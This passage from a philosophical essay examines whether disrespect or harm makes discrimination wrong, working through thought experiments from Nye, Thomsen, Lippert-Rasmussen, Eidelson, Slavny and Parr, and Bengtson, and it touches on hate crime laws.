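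Eleven differences might still matter together even if none matters much alone, but Nye answers that at least one step would then have to account for at least an eleventh of the moral difference. He thinks no step could justify exposing another child to an extra 1/11 risk of death, or taking seven years from a child with seventy-seven left to live.

Nye can divide a moral difference into elevenths without relying on the additive assumption. The total difference across a chain of cases is the sum of the differences between successive cases, whatever determines the size of each. He makes each change to a case that already contains the earlier changes, so he needn't assume that it would make the same difference elsewhere. Kagan's objection to generalising from one pair of cases therefore does not apply.

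The three-option test is more exposed to this problem because the test moves each factor into a new choice. Nye says that adding an option obviously can't lift a prohibition on another one, but he allows an exception, taken from Kamm. If Bugsy were among those who would die under the first option, we might reason that we may already leave him to die, so the second option does him no further wrong. The available options can therefore affect the force of a reason, and in other cases we would need to check that they don't.

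Nye's main support, though, is a general claim about each factor. We can know that a victim's skin colour doesn't make a death worse just by understanding what skin colour is, without comparing two deaths. We can know this uniform irrelevance without assuming additivity, but then the matched pairs only illustrate what we already knew. Uniform irrelevance is also less obvious for some of Nye's factors, such as whether the agent must make use of the victim, which Quinn thought important. And a feature that is not itself a reason can still change the strength of one. For example, being the only person nearby strengthens your reason to help someone who falls in the street.

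Skin colour is an awkward comparison in a discussion of discrimination. Suppose two murderers each kill a Black man, one choosing his victim at random and the other choosing him because he is Black. The victims' colour makes neither death worse than the other, yet many people think the second murder is worse. Nye could agree, because his claim is about the victim's colour, not the killer's reason for choosing him. But although race is irrelevant to how much a person's life matters, selecting people by race can still be morally relevant, and the irrelevance of race may be part of what makes such selection wrong.

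## Does disrespect make discrimination worse?

If choosing a murder victim because he is Black makes the murder worse, a natural explanation is that the killer treats his victim's life as worth less than other people's. The disrespect account extends this explanation to landlords, employers and anyone else who discriminates. Lippert-Rasmussen has tried to refute this account with the negative use of the contrast strategy. He describes pairs of acts that differ only in whether the agent shows disrespect, judges that the disrespectful act is no worse, and concludes that disrespect does not make discrimination wrong.

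### Two versions of the disrespect account

In 1992 Alexander held that wrongly judging someone to have lesser moral worth, and treating him accordingly, is "by itself sufficient to be judged immoral", however small the effects. On this view, Cole, the landlord who doesn't want a Black tenant, acts wrongly if he thinks Black people matter less, even if the man he rejects finds a similar flat the next day. In *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016), Alexander reviewed the explanations of wrongful discrimination that he and others had proposed and found none persuasive.

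Eidelson's version requires no such judgement. He writes that to respect a person as an equal, I must value her interests equally with other people's unless I have a good reason to discount them. An employer who has never wondered whether women matter less can still fail to do this, for example by considering what losing a job would mean for a man but not for a woman.

Respecting a person also involves respecting her autonomy, her capacity to run her own life. An employer might assume that a young woman will take a long childcare break and never ask about her plans. He could give her interests full weight and still fail to treat her as someone who decides such things for herself.

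The two sides can be hard to combine. In a 2025 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, Andreas Bengtson and Viki Møller Lyngby Pedersen ask whether people who have absorbed sexist, racist or ableist norms can disrespect themselves. Suppose a woman turns down a promotion because she has come to believe that women should not manage men. She seems to give her own interests too little weight, but the decision is hers. Bengtson and Pedersen show that the two-sided view of respect gives opposite verdicts on such cases, depending on how we specify the two sides and how they relate. They conclude that we need to distinguish at least four respect-based views.

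An objection to one of these views may therefore not apply to the others. Thomsen focuses on interests and leaves out autonomy, mainly for lack of space, but he expects his objections to apply to autonomy too, with some adjustment.

### What counts as giving someone too little weight

Thomsen considers Eidelson's version stronger because it covers disrespect both with and without false beliefs about a person's worth. He imagines a man, Friedrich Wilhelm, who correctly believes that men and women have equal moral standing. But Friedrich Wilhelm is neurotically ashamed of his own sexuality, so he fears and loathes women and often disregards what he owes them. His treatment of women can be disrespectful even though he is not mistaken about their worth.

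A false belief about the victim's moral standing is not enough to make discrimination disrespectful either. Suppose two people discriminate against a group in the same way, for the same statistical reasons. One believes members of the group have lower moral standing and the other believes they have equal standing, but neither belief affects how they act. Thomsen finds it very strange to call one act disrespectful and the other respectful. He proposes that discrimination is disrespectful if the agent gives less weight in her decision to the reasons that come from the victim's moral standing.

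We still need to know what the weight is lower than. Suppose two employers both prefer applicants from group B to applicants from group D. One looks down on D, and the other thinks D-people matter as much as they really do but that B-people matter far more than they really do. Both seem equally disrespectful towards D. Now suppose that each firefighter at a burning house can carry out either a baby or a caged parrot, and all of them choose babies. If a parrot's interests really do weigh less, the firefighters don't disrespect the parrots. With made-up weights, the possible tests give these results:

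| | Passed over: real weight, given weight | Preferred: real weight, given weight | Given less than its real weight? | Given less than the preferred group? | Given a smaller share of its real weight than the preferred group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer who looks down on D | 10, 5 | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employer who exalts B | 10, 10 | 10, 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firefighters | 2, 2 | 10, 10 | No | Yes | No |

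Thomsen adopts the test in the last column because it is the only one that gives the right answer in all three cases. A disrespectful agent discounts some people's interests more than others'.

Thomsen's test also doesn't depend on people being moral equals. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status* presents reasons, developed by Peter Singer and others, for doubting that they are. If they aren't, failing to treat people as equals can't be what makes discrimination wrong. But someone who discounts one group's interests more heavily than another's is still disrespectful on Thomsen's test, whatever the two groups' actual moral standing.

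### The experimenters and the Roses

Lippert-Rasmussen's argument, as Thomsen reconstructs it, has two premises:

1. All else being equal, a wrong-making factor makes an act intuitively worse.
2. In some cases, all else being equal, disrespect does not make discrimination intuitively worse.
3. So disrespect is not a wrong-making factor for discrimination.

Pairs of cases support premise 2. Lippert-Rasmussen directs his original pair against Alexander. Suppose animals have the same moral standing as human beings, and two people carry out painful experiments on animals for a small benefit to humans. Both have good justification for their beliefs about animals' moral standing, but the inegalitarian experimenter falsely believes that it is lower than humans', while the egalitarian experimenter correctly believes that it is equal.

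On Alexander's version, only the inegalitarian is disrespectful. Yet if either act is worse, it seems to be the egalitarian's, since he believes the animals matter as much as we do and hurts them anyway.

The two cases are not perfectly matched, because the egalitarian also acts against his own convictions. That could make his act worse and so hide whatever wrongness the false belief adds to the other act. But a defender of Alexander who gives this reply must say that a reasonable and sincere mistake about someone's worth counts in itself against an act. That is hard to believe, so the pair remains a serious problem for Alexander's version.

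Eidelson replies that both experimenters are disrespectful, because both fail to give the animals' interests the weight they deserve. On his view, disrespect depends on which considerations an agent treats as reasons, not just on what he believes. The egalitarian's act may seem worse because he shows *contempt*, an especially bad form of disrespect in which someone knows that others matter and disregards them anyway.

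Lippert-Rasmussen tests whether contempt makes discrimination worse by comparing two people, Red and White. Both perform painful experiments on people, mainly to conform, and both believe, falsely but with justification, that Yorks have lower moral standing than Lancasters. Red experiments only on Yorks, in line with her belief, while White experiments only on Lancasters, whom she believes to have higher standing. Only White shows contempt for the people she hurts, but Lippert-Rasmussen says it is unclear that she acts more wrongly than Red.

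This argument is weaker than it looks. Eidelson needs to claim only that contempt makes *some* disrespectful acts worse, and one pair of cases can't refute that without the ubiquity thesis. Even if it is unclear that White's act is worse, it may still be worse. Painful experiments on people are so appalling that we might miss a further wrong, as Trammell thought we might with Smith and Jones. In any case, both women are disrespectful on Eidelson's version, so comparing them can't show whether disrespect itself makes an act worse.

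### Two researchers and their rats

Thomsen tries to construct two cases that differ in disrespect, in Eidelson's sense. A serious disease affects many humans but no other animals. Two researchers want to test a possible cure. The tests are painful and dangerous, and they would work equally well on human volunteers or lab rats. The benefits are large enough that testing on the volunteers would be permissible. Both researchers choose rats because rats have lower moral standing than humans, but researcher A discounts the rats' interests and researcher B does not. Thomsen judges that A's choice is no worse than B's, although A may deserve some blame for the way he made it.

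Thomsen argues that A and B can reach the same decision, even though only A discounts the rats' interests, because the real balance of reasons may favour using rats. Suppose the harm of the tests would have a weight of 10 for the humans and 2 for the rats. B compares 10 with 2, A counts the rats' harm as 1 and compares 10 with 1, and both choose rats.

But this reply shows that A's discount has no effect on his choice, because he would have chosen rats without it. Thomsen himself objected to calling an act disrespectful because of a belief that has no effect on it, and the same objection seems to apply to A's discount. A defender of the disrespect account can therefore agree that A's act is no worse than B's and say that disrespect counts against an act only when the disrespect helps to produce the act.

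Eidelson could also reply that, on the Kantian view of moral standing he seems to favour, rats are not owed the respect that his account is about.

To meet both replies, we can replace the rats and the volunteers with two groups of patients, one Black and one white, whose interests weigh the same. A chooses the Black patients because he counts their pain for less. B has no preference, so he uses the ward nearest his office, where the Black patients are. Now A's discounting of their pain determines whom he chooses, and many people will think that his choice is worse than B's. So the rat case may show only that disrespect makes no difference when it doesn't affect the choice.

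### Doing right for the wrong reason

Thomsen also argues that the disrespect account condemns some acts that seem entirely innocent. Adam is deciding whether to invite two fellow students, Fatima and Christopher, to form a study group. Joining would benefit them equally, but both are shy and won't form a group unless he asks. Fatima is Arabic and Christopher is white. Thomsen describes three versions:

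- In Study Group 1, Adam gives the benefit to Fatima less weight because she is Arabic, so he invites only Christopher.
- In Study Group 2, Adam gives both benefits equal weight and also enjoys the company of Arabic people. He invites both.
- In Study Group 3, Adam discounts the benefit to Fatima as he did in Study Group 1, but his enjoyment of Arabic people's company exactly makes up for the discount. He invites both.

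Suppose each benefit has a real weight of 10 and Adam invites anyone whose total reaches 8. Christopher's total is 10 throughout.

| | Weight Adam gives to Fatima's benefit | Weight of enjoying her company | Fatima's total | Invited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study Group 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Study Group 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | Yes |
| Study Group 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes |

If disrespect counts against an act, it should count against Adam's invitation in Study Group 3 as much as against leaving Fatima out in Study Group 1, because he discounts her interests equally in both cases. But Thomsen thinks the invitation is not bad in any respect. Adam does the right thing for the wrong reason, and we can criticise him but not the invitation.

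Most people will probably agree about the invitation, but it is not discrimination. Thomsen himself holds that discrimination involves disadvantage, and Adam treats Fatima no worse than Christopher. Thomsen calls such cases disrespectful *non*discrimination. He is therefore arguing against the broader claim that disrespect counts against any act, and someone could reject that claim and still hold that disrespect counts against discriminating.

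According to Thomsen, Tom Parr defends a limit of this kind, claiming that disrespect bears on whether an act is permissible only if the act affects the person disrespected. Parr was responding to Arneson's case of a spiteful philosopher who stabs a voodoo doll of Justin Bieber without harming him. Thomsen points out that Adam's invitation does affect Fatima, so Parr's limit doesn't help here. A defender needs the stricter condition that the disrespect leads to its target being treated worse than others. That condition would be unwelcome to Parr, who argues, together with Adam Slavny, that a racist admissions officer acts wrongly even if she finds the applicants she rejects a place they like better.

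Shin (2009), in *The Substantive Principle of Equal Treatment*, would also reject the stricter condition. He holds that unequal treatment is objectionable when an act, given its rationale, expresses lesser respect for someone's moral standing. In one of his examples, a racist prosecutor tries to get harsher punishments for Black defendants than for white ones, but is so incompetent that he achieves the reverse. Shin thinks there is still an objection of unequal treatment, although he accepts that neither group is in the best position to make it, since the Black defendants benefit and the white defendants are only unintended victims.

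The prosecutor's conduct does seem objectionable, but he has abused his office and some white defendants have been punished too harshly. If his mistakes cancelled out exactly, so that every sentence was what it would have been under an honest prosecutor, the case would be much closer to Study Group 3. We would still want him dismissed, but perhaps because of what he was trying to do and might yet achieve, rather than because he treated any defendant badly.

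### What one exception can prove

Even if disrespect makes no difference in some of these pairs, Lippert-Rasmussen's conclusion also depends on premise 1, that a wrong-making factor makes an act worse whenever all else is equal. This premise is the ubiquity thesis applied to disrespect, and Thomsen's appeal to the reliability of our intuitions does not support it.

The gap is easy to miss because "wrong-making factor" has two meanings. If it means a factor that counts against *every* act that has it, premise 1 is plausible almost by definition, but the conclusion is only that disrespect does not count against every disrespectful act of discrimination. If it means a factor that counts against *some* acts, the conclusion is that disrespect never counts against discrimination, which is what an opponent of the account would like to show, but premise 1 is no longer obvious.

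Nobody concludes from cases of coerced promises that breaking a promise is never wrong-making. Likewise, the cases of the rats and the study group may show that disrespect is harmless when it is idle or when its target loses nothing, but we can't infer from them that Cole's contempt makes no difference to how wrong his refusal is.

Lippert-Rasmussen drew a similar inference about social salience earlier, in *Private Discrimination*. He compares racial discrimination against African Americans with otherwise comparable discrimination against people who come from Inverness or have an ancestor from there, however distant. He finds it very hard to see how a group's social salience could matter morally in itself, because the harm and hatred that usually accompany racial discrimination are only contingently connected with salience. That may be correct, but one such comparison would not rule out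 that salience is an intensifier, something that strengthens another reason.

A critic of the disrespect account has a good reply. Alexander and Eidelson do not say that disrespect *sometimes* counts against discrimination. Alexander says that it is sufficient for an act to be immoral, and Eidelson says that discrimination is intrinsically wrong "when and because" it manifests disrespect. Thomsen also reads the account as a claim about sufficiency. A claim about every case is false if there is one exception, so the critic doesn't need the ubiquity thesis at all. He can argue:

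1. If the disrespect account is true, disrespect counts with real weight against every disrespectful act of discrimination.
2. If something counts with real weight against an act, the act is at least slightly worse than a matched act without it.
3. In at least one matched pair, disrespectful discrimination is not even slightly worse.
4. So the disrespect account is false.

Step 2 assumes less about how reasons combine than the additive assumption does, because it allows disrespect to weigh more in some cases than in others. It would still fail if an act were only as wrong as its worst feature, since disrespect might then add nothing to the wrongness of a painful experiment. But it would be odd to insist that the disrespect had real weight there if removing it would have improved nothing. So the critic may reasonably rely on step 2, and a single convincing exception would refute the account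 as Alexander and Eidelson state it.

It would not refute a more modest account, on which disrespect counts against discriminating when it is what leads the agent to treat the victim worse. This version fits all the pairs so far, if we understand disrespect as Eidelson does:

| Pair | Where does disrespect lead to worse treatment? | What the modest account implies | What people tend to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
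| The animal experimenters | In both cases | Equally bad, unless contempt adds something | The egalitarian's act is worse, if either is |
| Red and White | In both cases | Equally bad, unless contempt adds something | No clear difference |
| Researchers A and B with rats | In neither | Equally good | No difference |
| Study Groups 2 and 3 | In neither | Equally good | No difference |
| Cole and Dunn | Only in Cole's | Cole's refusal is worse | Cole's refusal is worse |

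These conditions have independent support, which matters because adding conditions only to remove counterexamples would be suspect. Part of being discriminated against is being treated worse, and Thomsen's own example of the two people with statistical reasons suggests that an attitude that does not influence an act does not make it disrespectful.

However, the modest account is easier to defend against counterexamples than to establish. Its only positive support in the table comes from Cole and Dunn, and there is another explanation for why Cole seems worse.

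### The act or the agent?

Thomsen distinguishes two claims about disrespect. The *strong disrespect thesis* is that there is a pro tanto reason against disrespectful acts. The *weak disrespect thesis* is that disrespect reflects poorly on the agent's character or makes her liable to blame. Both could be true, but someone who accepts only the weak thesis can say that Cole is a worse man than Dunn even though their refusals are equally bad.

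Thomsen finds the weak thesis very plausible because it explains why we judge some disrespectful people more harshly than others. In his example, someone who thinks carefully about the evidence available in her society and falsely concludes that fish have no moral standing is merely unfortunate. A careless reasoner is to blame for her carelessness, and someone whose dislike of a group has shaped her beliefs about it is more to blame. The person who knows that her victims matter and disregards them out of animosity is the worst of all. These cases seem to differ in the agents.

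So when a disrespectful act strikes us as worse, we may be responding to the agent. Thomsen concludes that this reaction is evidence for the strong thesis only if defenders of the thesis show that the reaction is at least partly about the act. He also uses the weak thesis to improve on Eidelson's reply about contempt. The egalitarian experimenter seems worse because he has a worse character, whereas Red and White are about equally blameworthy, since White's belief is disrespectful of Yorks and not of the Lancasters she hurts.

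*It's Not the Thought That Counts* (Hellman 2005) also argues that lawyers who focus on a discriminator's intentions confuse how wrong the act was with how much the person is to blame. Hellman compares this to a debate about two bombers in a just war. One bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, and the other sets out to kill the same number of civilians. Some philosophers think that only the second raid is wrong, but others think that the pilots' intentions affect only how we should judge the pilots. Hellman would ask whether a law or decision violates norms of fair treatment, not what its author intended. She allows that other mental states can matter. An employer whose unconscious stereotypes distort how he reads a woman's record is classifying her by sex, whatever he intends.

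In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses the distinction to defend the view that discrimination which does the most moral good is not wrong. He allows that we can still criticise the discriminator's reasoning or character, for example when the discriminator had reason to expect harm. And since discriminatory acts are usually harmful, we should cultivate characters that don't incline us to perform them.

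The weak thesis also creates a problem for Thomsen. If our reactions to agents distort our judgements of acts, they can hide real differences between acts as well as create apparent ones. The egalitarian experimenter's bad character might make his act look at least as bad as the inegalitarian's when it isn't. So Thomsen can't treat the judgement that two acts are equally bad as reliable while discounting the judgement that one is worse.

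We need to change the cases of Cole and Dunn before we use them to test the strong thesis. Dunn tossed a coin, so the applicant he rejected had an even chance of getting the flat, whereas the applicant Cole rejected had none. Thomsen avoids this problem in Study Group 3 by giving Fatima the same chance of an invitation as she would have had if she were white. We can do something similar by supposing that Dunn always lets to the applicant whose surname comes first in the alphabet, and that the Black applicant's surname comes second.

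One way to separate the act from the agent is to ask what a third person has reason to do. Suppose a letting assistant learns how each landlord chose and can get him to choose again fairly, with no further consequences for anyone else. If Cole's contempt bears only on his character, she has no more reason to step in against him than against Dunn. Many people will think she has more reason, because Cole's applicant is losing the flat through someone's contempt. This judgement supports the strong thesis, at least for cases like Cole's, but not decisively. Contempt like his usually does further damage, and we may find it hard to ignore that damage even when the example excludes it.

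### Does prejudice make an assault worse?

Criminal laws that punish hate crimes more severely raise the same question. Suppose two men are each beaten by a stranger and suffer the same injuries. One attacker wanted a fight and chose the nearest person, and the other chose his victim for being gay. Many people think the second attack is worse and deserves a longer sentence.

Hurd and Moore (2004), in *Punishing Hatred and Prejudice*, distinguish possible justifications for hate crime laws. On their *wrongdoing thesis*, an offender who acts from group hatred or prejudice does a greater wrong to his victim, or to the victim's community, than an otherwise identical offender without that motive. Other defenders of these laws appeal to culpability, or how much the offender is to blame. The wrongdoing thesis resembles the strong disrespect thesis, and the appeal to culpability resembles the weak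 one.

The resemblance is not exact, because the wrongdoing thesis also covers harm to the community. If gay men in the town hear about the attack and stop going out at night, the attack is worse for a reason that defenders of the harm account can accept. To test whether disrespect alone makes the attack worse, we would have to suppose that nobody learns why the attacker chose his victim. Many people would still think his attack worse, but without the community's fear it is harder to say whether they are judging the attack or the attacker.

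The name "hate crime" may also draw attention to the wrong attitude. In *Hate or Bias Crime Laws*, Simons considers *selective indifference*. We might illustrate this with a factory owner who dumps poisonous waste beside a Black neighbourhood because he cares less about poisoning its residents than about poisoning white people. The owner may not hate anyone. Simons concludes that in principle hatred is not necessary for what we call a hate crime, and often not sufficient. He thinks the difficulty of defining and proving selective indifference might justify lawmakers' reluctance to include it. The owner's attitude is very close to what Eidelson calls disrespect, so on Eidelson's account the dumping is wrong in the same way as a racist assault.

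Prejudice might also matter more in some crimes than in others. The FBI's definition of a hate crime, quoted in *Hate Crime Legislation as an Antidote to Hate Ideology*, covers offences against people or property motivated "in whole or in part" by bias, so it includes both racist graffiti and violent attacks. A racist slogan on someone's front door is far worse than a meaningless scribble, whereas a racist murder may be only a little worse than a murder for money. Someone who sees no difference between the two murders can still think that prejudice makes the graffiti worse.

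## Can discrimination be wrong when it harms nobody?

The strangers who beat the two men did equal damage, so comparing their attacks can show at most that prejudice makes a harmful act worse. But if somebody discriminates without harming anyone and still acts wrongly, harm can't be what makes all wrongful discrimination wrong. This is the positive use of the contrast strategy, so one convincing case would be enough. The case has to be free of harm, though, and people disagree about what harm is.

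### Worse off than what?

Lippert-Rasmussen gives the most developed harm account in his 2014 book *Born Free and Equal*. He holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative situation without it. The people it harms need not be its targets. In *Private Discrimination*, he imagines that discrimination against one ethnic minority turns out to harm only a different minority, and he doubts that we would feel much relief.

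Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that the same loss can matter more or less depending on who suffers it. On this view, which Arneson had set out in another context, a loss is morally worse the larger it is, the worse off the person is over her lifetime, and the more she deserves to avoid it. Lippert-Rasmussen does not say how much weight each factor has. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a life is the square root of the well-being in it. If someone's well-being falls from 25 to 16, the moral value of her life falls by 1, from 5 to 4. If it falls from 100 to 91, she also loses 9 units of well-being, but the moral value of her life falls by only about 0.46. As for desert, a discriminator presumably deserves less because he discriminates, so a harm to him counts for less than the same harm to his victim.

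This explains why ordinary discrimination is usually worse than affirmative action, which tends to take from people who are better off. It also means harmful discrimination can be permissible. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that a law keeping women out of certain work would be justified if it produced the most moral value. But if men were already better off than women, their gains would have to exceed women's losses.

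We still need to know which alternative situation is the "suitable" one. Lippert-Rasmussen considers three:

- On the *Straightforward Account*, we ask how the person would have fared if this act had not happened.
- On the *No-Discrimination Baseline*, we also remove every later act of discrimination by anyone else.
- On the *Ideal Baseline*, we suppose that everyone acts permissibly from that moment on.

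The choice matters in one of his own examples. The head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish lecturer over a promotion. The lecturer has to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off than if he had stayed. Suppose his well-being in America is at level 12, and that it would have been at 3 if he had stayed under the Nazis and at 14 in a Germany where nobody persecuted Jews. The head's act then benefits the lecturer on the Straightforward Account but harms him on the other two.

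### Helen's applicants

Slavny and Parr (2016), in *Harmless Discrimination*, point out that a defender of the harm account could also reply to this example that the head had every reason to expect that he would damage the lecturer's life, and that he added to a system that did terrible harm to Jews in general. So they construct a case where none of these replies works.

Helen is a racially prejudiced admissions officer at Cambridge who doesn't want to spend time around dark-skinned students. She has read *Born Free and Equal* and thinks it would be wrong to harm them. She therefore rejects dark-skinned applicants but uses her connections to get each of them a place at Oxford, which they like just as much and which would not otherwise have admitted them. These are extra places, so nobody else loses out.

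Helen's rejections reliably harm nobody, because she would not reject anyone she couldn't place elsewhere. She hides her discrimination so well that people think of her as a champion of racial equality, so she doesn't encourage others to discriminate. Her rejections also do no harm on the other baselines, because the applicants suffer no later wrongs at Cambridge.

A remaining reply is that losing a place at Cambridge is perhaps a harm to each applicant, even though Oxford makes up for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a loss of this kind a *local* disadvantage. Slavny and Parr remove the local loss in a second version of the case, where Helen admits the applicants to Cambridge and gives them the option of Oxford too. In a third, the applicants prefer Oxford, so she does them a favour.

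| Version | What Helen does | Worse off overall? | Any local loss? | Treated worse than white applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects them, finds them an Oxford place they like equally | No | Yes | Yes, by Cambridge |
| 2 | Admits them and adds the Oxford option | No | No | No |
| 3 | Admits them and adds an Oxford option they prefer | No, better off | No | No, better |

Slavny and Parr think Helen acts wrongly even in the third version, and that the most promising explanation is her motive, the wish to avoid dark-skinned students. They conclude that a theory of wrongful discrimination has to consider the discriminator's motives as well as what happens to the victim.

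The last column of the table is a difficulty for them because removing the local loss also removes the disadvantage that makes an act discrimination *against* somebody. Thomsen notices this but treats it as a matter of terminology, since he assumes no moral difference between discriminating against people and discriminating in their favour. The difference is substantive, however, for anyone who thinks disrespect counts against an act only when it leads to worse treatment. Someone with this view can agree that Helen acts wrongly in the first version but must deny it in the third.

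A defender of the harm account might say that Helen's contempt is itself a harm, even if the applicants never feel it. Some harms do seem to go unfelt. Slavny and Parr imagine a philosopher who spends ten years on a brilliant book, then loses faith in it and stops caring whether it is published. A colleague destroys the manuscript, and she never finds out. Arguably, he has harmed her. But if every insult to a person's equal worth is also a harm, the harm account includes the disrespect account and no longer competes with it.

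Slavny and Parr also argue that harm does not fully explain the wrong even when discrimination does a lot of harm. If Oxford makes no offers, Helen's rejections deprive the applicants of a good education, and she acts more wrongly than before. But her motive is the same, so it presumably contributes as much to the wrong as it did in the harmless case. They add that most people would condemn Helen without asking whether anyone lost out. This second point is weak. We also condemn drunk drivers without asking whether they hit anyone, because drunk driving is dangerous.

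### The drunken bet

Thomsen first questions whether Helen disrespects anybody. A desire to avoid certain people, such as snobs, need not involve counting their interests for less. To set this doubt aside, he supposes that Helen also gives too little weight to dark-skinned students' interests. He then lists other features of the third version that could explain why it seems wrong.

The example may still involve some harm. A Cambridge with only light-skinned students and an Oxford with only dark-skinned ones could deepen racial divisions, even if both taught equally well. We can remove this worry by supposing that, without Helen, dark-skinned students would be over-represented at Cambridge and under-represented at Oxford. But the students might also guess her motive and feel humiliated. Thomsen doesn't see how to rule that out without having Helen deceive them, and the deception could itself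 affect our judgement.

Helen also breaks the rules of her job. An admissions officer should set her personal tastes aside, and Thomsen thinks we would be similarly troubled if she wanted to avoid people whose names begin with a consonant. Many people also believe that places should go to the best-qualified applicants. Finally, Helen is a racist, and our low opinion of her may affect how we judge what she does.

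To test whether disrespect adds anything to these features, Thomsen changes Helen's motive. In his version she has no racial prejudice and gives everyone's interests their proper weight, but she has made a drunken bet with friends that she can subvert the admissions process along racial lines without being caught. She carefully arranges the Oxford offers because she wants the applicants to be no worse off. Thomsen finds this case very similar to the third version, so removing the disrespect seems to have made no difference.

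This is a legitimate way to block Slavny and Parr's inference. If Helen's conduct seems about as bad without disrespect, we don't need disrespect to explain why it seemed bad before. But one pair of cases that seem about equally bad can't show that disrespect never makes an act worse.

The cases are not well matched either. Thomsen has replaced one bad motive with another, since the second Helen sorts people by race to win a bet. Even if both cases seem equally wrong, that doesn't show that the first motive added nothing to the wrong. A better control would change only Helen's motive, to a decent one. Suppose she breaks the same rules for the same applicants because Oxford teaches the subject they care about most. Many people would think this much less wrong, if it is wrong at all. That favours Slavny and Parr, although we would also think better of Helen herself.

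The drunken bet is also awkward for the harm account, because if Helen acts wrongly but harms nobody, there is a wrong without harm. A defender can answer that Helen wrongs her employer, the university, and that this wrong is not *discrimination*. Hellman says something similar about an official who turns away people whose names begin with A. Slavny and Parr reply that Helen wrongs the applicants as well as the university. They also describe a racist millionaire who has no employer to wrong. He gives money to people he picks from the phone book, skipping those he dislikes on racist grounds. They say he harms nobody, but Thomsen rightly objects that he does harm the people he skips, because they would otherwise have received money.

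Cole, the landlord who doesn't want a Black tenant, is a cleaner example. Suppose that before refusing a Black applicant, Cole secretly finds him a flat he likes better at the same rent. Cole has no employer, the applicant never learns why he was refused, and Cole then sells his own flat. Many people will still think the refusal wrong, and a defender of the harm account will say that they are condemning Cole rather than his act. Another change to the example seems unlikely to settle this, because the motive that Slavny and Parr think makes the act wrong is also what makes us think badly of Cole.

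### When a bad motive affects nobody

Parr (2019), in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, sets out the condition with which he answers Arneson's case of the man sticking pins in a Justin Bieber doll. A bad intention can make a discriminatory act wrong only if there is some probability that the act will affect its target. (Thomsen's article came out later, so Parr doesn't discuss the drunken bet.)

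Parr imagines Marta, a Hispanic lawyer who applies to a firm whose hiring committee doesn't want Hispanic colleagues. The committee accepts her application but uses its contacts to make sure the firm she likes best offers her better terms. She doesn't know the motive and is grateful. The committee affects Marta, so its prejudice can make its act wrong, whereas the man with the pins has no effect on Bieber.

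The effect need not be harmful or change the outcome. Parr thinks the committee would still wrong Marta if another firm would have treated her in the same way. He also does not require a real chance of an effect. If the committee resolves to discriminate only on a sunny day and it rains, the committee still wrongs her, even if the laws of nature had already settled the weather. It is enough that the agent believes there is a chance, or that the evidence suggests one, or that the act does affect its target. So the man with the doll acts wrongly if he believes the pins might work.

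The condition explains why the doll is no counterexample, but it gives no independent reason to think that motives make acts wrong. Parr admits that relying only on intuitions about such cases is unsatisfactory. The condition also seems to conflict with a case that Slavny and Parr counted as wrongful but harmless in the earlier article. A firm's staff vote on an appointment, and one of them votes against an applicant because of her skin colour, although he knows his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. On Parr's condition, it is hard to see how his vote could be wrong unless merely receiving a hostile vote counts as being affected.

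### Killing someone because of his race

In *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, Bengtson argues against the harm account with a case that is harmful in the ordinary sense. Gunner wants to kill someone. He sees a Black person and a white person, and shoots the Black person because he believes Black people are morally inferior. The victim dies instantly and painlessly, and nobody else suffers or ever finds out.

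Philosophers have long found it hard to explain why death is bad for the person who dies, since a dead person no longer exists to be badly off. Bengtson argues that the harm account inherits this problem. The usual solution is that death harms us by depriving us of the life we would have had. On this view, Gunner does not harm his victim by shooting him if the victim had only misery ahead of him, or if a truck was about to hit him. Yet Gunner still wrongs him in both cases.

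Other solutions appeal to the victim's past. One holds that death is bad because it is a decline from a good life. Bengtson adapts this to say that Gunner harms his victim by ending a life free of discrimination, but that fails if the victim had faced discrimination all his life. Another, from Frances Kamm, holds that death is worse for those who have had less good in their lives. Adapted in the same way, it fails if the victim had never faced discrimination. Bengtson also considers the victim's preference not to suffer discrimination. But the victim might have lacked that preference without Gunner knowing it, and we would have to accept the controversial claim that events can harm people after they die. An account that condemns Gunner for his belief or for what his act expresses doesn't depend on the victim's past or preferences, or on whether people can be harmed after death.

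The adapted versions are rather strained, because those who think death is a decline from a good life don't usually measure the goodness of a life by how little discrimination it contained. Most people also accept that killing normally harms the victim, whatever they think about the puzzle. Bengtson makes a stronger point in passing. If Gunner had tossed a coin to choose his victim, he would have done just as much harm, but Bengtson thinks the racist killing is more wrong, or wrong in a further way. This has little to do with death, since we could say the same if Gunner had broken the victim's arm. It is the same question that hate crimes raise, and a defender of the harm account can again reply that choosing a victim by race makes Gunner a worse man.

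Lippert-Rasmussen's version also implies that if the Black man was worse off than the white man and both had the same amount to lose, killing him was the worse outcome, which flipping a coin would have produced only half the time. But Bengtson can place Gunner in a society without racial inequality, where he is the only racist. In that case, how badly off the victim was gives no reason to think the killing worse.

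### Losing out anyway

Suppose a manager fires a woman because she is a woman, when his superior was about to fire her anyway. She is no worse off than she would have been without the sexist decision. Yet he seems to have wronged her, and perhaps to have harmed her.

Berndt Rasmussen (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, starts from a recent harm account and tries to improve it. On her revised account, we judge the wrongness of discrimination by comparing how the victim actually fares with how that same person fares in the relevant counterfactual situation. How other people fare doesn't enter into the comparison. Everything then depends on which situation is relevant. Take a job to be worth 10 to the woman and unemployment 4:

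| Why the superior would have fired her | Actual level | Without the manager's act | Without any discrimination | If everyone acted permissibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a woman | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| She gave trade secrets to a competitor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, we can say that the manager harmed her if we choose either of the last two baselines. It would be absurd if two sexists could each escape blame by pointing to the other. In the second row, which adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, no baseline helps, because her superior had a legitimate reason to fire her. To stipulate that the relevant situation is one in which she keeps her job, we would need a reason to ignore the trade secrets. Bengtson similarly objects that the harm account needs a non-arbitrary way to pick its alternative situation, and he cites Berndt Rasmussen on how difficult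 this is.

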